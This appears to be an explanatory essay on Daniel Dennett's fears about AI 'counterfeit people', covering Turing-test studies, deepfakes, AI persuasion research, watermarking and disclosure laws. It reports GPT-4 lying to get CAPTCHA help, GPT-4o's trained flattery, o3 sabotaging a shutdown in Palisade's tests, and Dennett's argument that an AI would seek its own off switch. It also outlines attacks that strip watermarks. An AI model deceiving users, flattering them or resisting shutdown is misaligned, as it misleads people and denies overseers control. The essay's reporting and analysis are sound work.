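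Dennett thought software could go the same way. People treat fluent programs as persons almost automatically. Developers and users keep copying and changing these programs, and they have a reason to make more copies of the versions that hold people's attention best. Manipulative programs may end up everywhere, even if nobody set out to make one. Dennett told Tufts Now that evolution requires only high-fidelity copying and very fast mutation, and that it "can get out of hand".

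Dennett borrowed a distinction from Darwin, who had pointed out that people domesticate a species by controlling its reproduction. Rats and pigeons thrive alongside us, but we don't decide which of them breed. Feral pigs descend from animals whose breeding we once controlled, and they can be extremely destructive. Dennett said feral software had already arrived. He also mentioned his friend Susan Blackmore, the author of *The Meme Machine*, who had long predicted a new kind of replicator, technological memes that other software can copy without help from a human mind.

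ChatGPT was not feral by Darwin's test in 2023, though, because OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and decided which versions to run. The word "feral" better describes a model that anyone can download and alter, because its developer can't recall the copies.

Sommers made the more basic objection that memes, the ideas and habits that spread from one mind to another, are too ill-defined to evolve. Nobody can say where one meme ends and the next begins, so nobody can say whether a meme has been copied. This is a serious problem for a general theory of culture, but less serious for software, since a computer can copy a file exactly and anyone can compare the two versions. The problem returns if what spreads is something vaguer, such as a chatbot's charming manner.

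Dennett's favourite story about the danger was that GPT-4 had tricked a person into solving a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. He told Tufts Now that GPT-4 had apparently figured out that testers were probing it, evaded their control and got the person's help by claiming to be visually impaired. OpenAI's report of March 2023 describes the lie as part of a test that outside evaluators had set up, and does not describe an escape. Even in Dennett's version, the story is a poor example of evolution. GPT-4 told a lie that was useful for finishing its task, and nobody had bred it from earlier models that were good at fooling people about CAPTCHAs.

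### Passing for human

When Dennett wrote the essay, he had little experimental evidence that chatbots could pass for human in open conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, at the University of California San Diego, have since supplied it in a study first released in 2025. Each judge chatted by text with a person and a program at the same time, and had five minutes to decide which was which. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that 126 students and 158 people from an online survey platform took part. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so it seemed human more often than the real people did. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, which was not reliably more often than they picked the people it competed with. When Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations,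 judges still chose GPT-5 over the person 59% of the time.

The programs managed this only when the researchers gave them detailed instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without the character, GPT-4.5's score fell to 36%. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so. This fits the picture of a human forger better than that of feral software, because someone had to decide to make a counterfeit and write the instructions, which took little more than a paragraph.

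The judges also made the test fairly easy for the programs. Rapaport reports that Dennett distinguished two ways of giving a Turing test, "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". Most of these judges made small talk, and they tended to trust typing mistakes and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a similar weakness in Finland, where a leading model passed a Turing test partly because the judges underestimated how well an AI could imitate Finnish language and culture. People are therefore vulnerable partly because they lack up-to-date knowledge of what the programs can do.

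Spoken conversation was still harder to fake in early 2026. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges were right about 73% of the time overall and recognised about 84% of the dialogues between a person and a machine. This is only modestly reassuring for the woman whose son's voice was cloned, because a fraudster can write the words himself and use the machine only for the voice.

### The chatbot that users wanted back

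GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025. In Jones and Bergen's test, it persuaded judges that it was human only 21% of the time when it wasn't given a character to play, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Yet many people became very attached to GPT-4o.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter users and praise bad ideas along with good ones. It withdrew the update within days. The company said that using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. That August, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users campaigned to have the older model back, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers.

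The campaigners knew that GPT-4o was software, so it had not passed as a person. They are much more like the man with the companion app, and they show that a program can win people's loyalty without fooling them about what it is. They also did roughly what Dennett's theory predicts, by preferring one version to its successor and so keeping it running. But GPT-4o was still domesticated in Darwin's sense, because OpenAI had been able to withdraw the most flattering version in April and made the decision to bring GPT-4o back.

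Adele Lopez described something closer to feral software in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 post on the website LessWrong. She had collected cases in which a chatbot, often GPT-4o, took on a mystical persona in long conversations and encouraged its user to spread the word. Users then posted the persona's writings online, including prompts meant to call up a similar character in someone else's chatbot. No company decides which of these texts people copy, and because the thing copied is a text, Sommers's complaint about vague memes has less force. Lopez's cases are good evidence that such personas can spread through their users, but weaker evidence that the personas are evolving, which would require showing that later ones are better at getting people to copy them.

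A program can become deceptive through training as well as through selection by users. During training, a developer repeatedly adjusts a model to produce more of the answers that score well. If the people rating the answers prefer one that hides a mistake to one that admits it, the model can learn to hide mistakes before any customer uses it. GPT-4o's flattery came about largely in this way, although the ratings came from users. A company that finds such behavior can change what it rewards and retrain the model, but it can't do much about a prompt that people have already copied all over the internet.

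## How fake people could destroy trust, and what Dennett wanted done

A cloned voice harms the person it fools, but Dennett worried more about everybody else, who would hear about such frauds and stop believing real voices. He never laid the argument out in steps. Pieced together from the essay and the interviews, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI makes fake people cheap, and soon nobody will be able to tell them from real ones on a screen or a phone.
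2. People can check everyone they deal with, but constant checking is costly even where it works.
3. Most people won't keep it up. They will become either paranoid or apathetic, as Dennett told the BBC.
4. Contracts, shared knowledge and democracy all depend on people believing what others tell them.
5. So a society that can't tell who is speaking may lose all of these, and its civilisation with them.

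In 2023, Eric Horvitz warned of a "post-epistemic" world, in which nobody knows what is going on because AI systems can manipulate people and create alternative realities. Dennett told Marchese he found it extremely frightening that Horvitz could even utter the phrase. In the part of the interview that Why Evolution Is True reprints, he said that the most reliable path to truth is communication between people who devote serious time to finding it. If he could not tell whether the mathematicians who had vouched for Wiles's proof existed, he would no longer have a reason to believe it.

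Dennett tended not to distinguish trust that a speaker is human from trust in what a machine says. A woman who hears her son's voice on the phone needs to know whether it is him or an AI clone. When she asks a chatbot which pills are safe to take together, she already knows it is a machine and needs its answer to be right. A label saying "this is an AI" would protect her from the cloned voice but not from a wrong answer about the pills.

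### Extinction, and "Yawn!"

In May 2023, Dennett signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yet in The Spectator's *Daniel Dennett's last interview* (2024), he said "Yawn!" about the fear that a general AI would become conscious, come alive and enslave us.

The two are easier to reconcile than they look, because the statement doesn't mention consciousness or say how AI might kill everyone. Someone who expects civilisation to collapse for lack of trust could sign it. But the collapse of civilisation is not extinction, so Dennett signed a stronger claim than his argument supported.

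Dennett also took dangerous machines seriously. He asked Keating to imagine that some institution held his off switch. Getting control of it would be one of his highest priorities, Dennett said, and a smart machine with enough autonomy would be "pretty good at it". He thought AI agents would be natural psychopaths because they are more or less immortal. He also agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that programs might start copying themselves after a few mistakes by second-rate engineers.

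People who fear superintelligence have used the off-switch argument for years, and it works just as well if the machine isn't conscious. Dennett probably yawned because he thought people could decline to build such machines, whereas fake people had already arrived. Schliesser, writing on Crooked Timber (2023), thought the extinction story also had more money and more powerful interests behind it than Dennett's warning.

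### Can people tell, and do they check?

The claim that people can't spot fakes has held up well. Jones and Bergen's judges often mistook a program for the human in a text conversation. In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024), Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers on fake images, voices and videos. People were right about 55% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

Checking is sometimes easy. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) recounts how fraudsters took $25 million from the engineering firm Arup in January 2024 by filling a video conference with AI-generated participants. An employee could probably have stopped them by calling a colleague on a known number. The FBI now advises families to agree on a secret word as a similar check. But a secret word can't verify a stranger's video on social media, where people hardly seem to check at all.

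*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines how people responded when an Israeli news presenter posted a fake recording of Sudan's army chief in March 2024. In it, the general seemed to have ordered an attack on civilians. Most commenters distrusted the post, but mainly because it clashed with their politics. Only 10.3% of comments mentioned AI. Some believed the recording and explained it away. The commenters judged the recording by who had posted it and whose side it helped, as people did with rumours long before AI, and were neither paranoid nor apathetic.

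Elections since 2024 have been a fair test of Dennett's fear, and the results have been less dramatic than he expected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that fake videos in India's 2024 campaign showed two film actors endorsing a party. A nastier case came in Ireland's 2025 presidential election, which *CivicBench* (2026) cites in its work on detecting fake political video. Days before polling, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, but she won with 63% of the vote.

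In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan judged that half of the deepfakes were not meant to deceive anyone, and that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI, for example by hiring an impersonator. This supports Sommers's objection that the harms Dennett feared do not need AI. Society had already coped with forged letters and doctored photographs.

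### The liar's dividend

However, Dennett's argument doesn't require many successful fakes. If people know that fakes exist, a guilty politician can call a real recording fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. In September 2025, a video showed someone throwing things out of a White House window. Donald Trump said the video was AI-generated after his own team had indicated that it was real, and added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

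Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the tactic on more than 15,000 Americans in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). Participants learned of a scandal involving a politician, and some then saw him dismiss the story as misinformation. The denial won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but it had little effect when the evidence was a video. The researchers ran these experiments before people could generate convincing video from a typed sentence. If people come to doubt video as much as they doubt text, the same denial may start to work against video too.

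Surveys don't yet show the collapse Dennett predicted. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025, which covered 48 markets, 40% of people said they trusted most news most of the time, the same as in 2023. The Pew Research Center found that 34% of Americans thought most people could be trusted in 2023–24, down from 46% in 1972. But the figure had already fallen to 34% by 2018, before ChatGPT was released. These questions are broad, though, and someone who no longer believes an urgent phone call may still say that most people can be trusted.

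Warnings can also do damage. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues tested fact-checks and media-literacy advice on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong (*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, 2024). Both reduced participants' belief in false claims, but also in true ones. Dennett wanted to scare his audiences and may have made some of them a little more paranoid.

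### Talking people round

Sommers's objection is weaker for conversation. A doctored photograph can't answer a viewer's doubts, and a human campaigner can talk to only a few people at a time.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss politics with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for about nine minutes, then rated it again. Across set-ups, the conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points relative to a control group. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

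Dennett had expected counterfeit people to exploit our fears and anxieties, but in these trials the best tactic was to supply a lot of facts. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model and tactics would move people 15.9 points, but about 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors don't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Still, such a conversation could leave people more convinced and worse informed, which is close to what Dennett feared would happen to shared knowledge.

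A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. So AI won by saying more in the time available, and the study shows no sign of a hypnotic power that people can't resist.

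People also act on what a chatbot tells them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that talking to a chatbot made people more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address, by an average of 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. All eight tactics tested worked, but supplying facts was the least effective. Most of the gain came from people who already supported the cause.

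Chatbots have had similar effects on support for candidates. In *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) describe an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. In all of these trials, though, the researchers had recruited people to talk to the chatbot. Voters at home can close the chat, and campaigns may find it much harder to get their attention than to persuade them once they have it.

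### Taking a model's word

Millions of people start conversations with AI models themselves because they want to know something. Whether they should believe the answer depends partly on whether the model declines to answer when it would otherwise have to guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess on questions they can't answer correctly. In its autumn 2026 tests, some leading models guessed often, while others usually declined to answer. This is not an overall error rate, since it excludes the questions each model answered correctly.

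Users can't tell a model's guesses from facts by its tone, which is the same for both. But the differences between models suggest that developers can do a lot about this. They also suggest that Dennett's picture of a general loss of trust is too simple. If users knew which models were more reliable, it would be sensible to trust those more, as we do with people.

### Whose alarm?

In his post on Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher suggests that people with advanced degrees may be alarmed about fake people partly because they fear losing status, as well as because they fear for civilisation. He takes up Worstall's point that kings punished forgers partly to protect their own power. Several early studies had found that generative AI helped less skilled workers most and highly skilled ones least. If they are right, it would erode the advantage of people with advanced degrees, among whom Danaher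 counts himself.

Danaher admits that this is speculation, that the studies were early, and that the owners of the technology may gain far more than any worker. He also says that it doesn't answer Dennett's fears about manipulation. It isn't a very convincing explanation of Dennett in particular. Dennett was 81, retired and famous, with little to lose, and his essay attacked the companies that Danaher expects to gain most.

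Danaher also reports Schliesser's more direct objection to Dennett's claim that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed. Schliesser thinks consent is enough, and that voters have always been badly informed. This is a good reply to the idea that democracy needs well-read citizens, but a weaker one to the example of the fake Irish bulletin, because voters who think a candidate has withdrawn don't know what they are choosing between.

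### Marks on money and marks on machines

Dennett's favourite remedy was to watermark AI products, an idea he took from banknotes. Many countries print a pattern of small rings on their notes, known as the EURion constellation, and many colour copiers will not copy anything that carries it. He told Keating that the law could require every manufacturer of hardware that connects to the internet to build in a detector for the AI watermark.

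The comparison is flawed because removing the watermark from an AI fake makes it more convincing, while leaving the rings off a forged note makes it less convincing, since genuine notes have them.

Watermarks in text work by nudging the choice of words. In the scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a secret rule uses the previous word to divide the vocabulary into green and red words, and the model leans towards green. If half the vocabulary is green, a detector that finds $G$ green words in a text of $T$ words calculates

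$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

This is how many standard deviations the count is above the number expected by chance. A person who writes 200 words will use about 100 green ones. If the detector finds 140, $z$ is about 5.7, which would happen by chance in fewer than one text in ten million. The method needs a fairly long text in which the model had a real choice of words, so it does badly with a one-line reply.

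Watermarking also fails against anyone determined to remove it. *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), by Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, describes a general attack. The attacker changes a small piece of the text, keeps the change if the text is still good, and repeats this until the watermark is gone. Kassis and Hengartner's *UnMarker* (2025) attacked image watermarks and cut the best detection rate among the more robust ones to 43%. And someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can often switch the watermark off.

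Dennett said that releasing a counterfeit person without a watermark would clearly be deliberate, so a missing watermark would help prove bad intent. But the police would still have to find the culprit.

Everyday devices have barely begun to detect fakes. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a standard digital label to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave users any sign that it was fake. Some new phones take a more promising approach and attach a signed record to genuine photographs. This is much closer to how banknotes work, because the mark is on the real thing and a forger has to fake that mark.

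### Disclosure, fines and prison

By December 2026, laws in the EU and India required much of the labelling that Dennett had asked for. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must say so, with looser rules for art and satire. Developers must also put machine-readable marks on what their systems generate, though EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone this duty to 2 December for systems already on the market. India has required prominent labels and permanent markers since February 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

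California had a law of this kind before Dennett wrote his essay. Since 2019, the state has banned bots that hide what they are in order to sell something or influence a vote. Since January 2026, operators of companion chatbots must also tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could think it was human. They must remind users they know are minors that it is an AI at least every three hours.

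These laws address the deception, but they may not make AI-written arguments less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy and told some of them that an AI was the author. Most of these people believed the label, but the arguments persuaded them just as much as they persuaded the other participants (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025).

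The penalties also differ from what Dennett wanted, since he called for prison and neither Article 50 nor California's companion law provides for it. He told Keating that counterfeiting money could bring ten years, though the maximum in the United States is twenty. A company that breaks Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Google, the maximum would be more than ten billion dollars. Under the California law, an injured user can sue for $1,000 per violation or the actual damage, whichever is greater.

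Laws that punish deepfakes with prison have targeted particular uses. South Korea allows up to seven years for campaign deepfakes in the 90 days before an election. A 2025 US law allows up to two years for publishing intimate deepfakes of an adult without consent. Even a blatant political fake may not lead to prison. In January 2024, the consultant Steve Kramer arranged calls in which a fake Joe Biden voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. Regulators fined him $6 million, but in 2025 a jury acquitted him of the criminal charges.

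Dennett also wanted strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product does even if nobody can prove negligence or bad intent. Europe has moved partway towards this with new product liability rules, which cover products sold after 9 December 2026. The rules treat software as a product, so an injured person has to prove that it was defective but not that the maker was careless. They cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not a loss of public trust, and it is hard to see who could sue for that.

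### Shame and the off switch

Dennett also wanted people to look down on developers who make their products seem human, a remedy that needed no legislation. But shame doesn't work well on a company that can use it as publicity. In the autumn of 2025, a start-up called Friend covered the New York subway with advertisements for an AI companion worn as a necklace, and passengers scrawled insults on them. The founder said he had left plenty of white space on the posters for that purpose.

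Finally, Dennett wanted AI systems to remain "smart machines, not artificial colleagues", that people power and can unplug. But companies now sell agents as co-workers that can work for hours with little supervision. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 model some maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. In 7 of 100 runs, the model sabotaged the shutdown despite instructions to allow it. It may simply have learned in training to finish its tasks, without the wish to survive that Dennett assumed in his story about the switch.

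So far, people have done more than machines to keep AI systems from being shut down. In 2025, users protested and got OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, and many of them protested again when the company removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.
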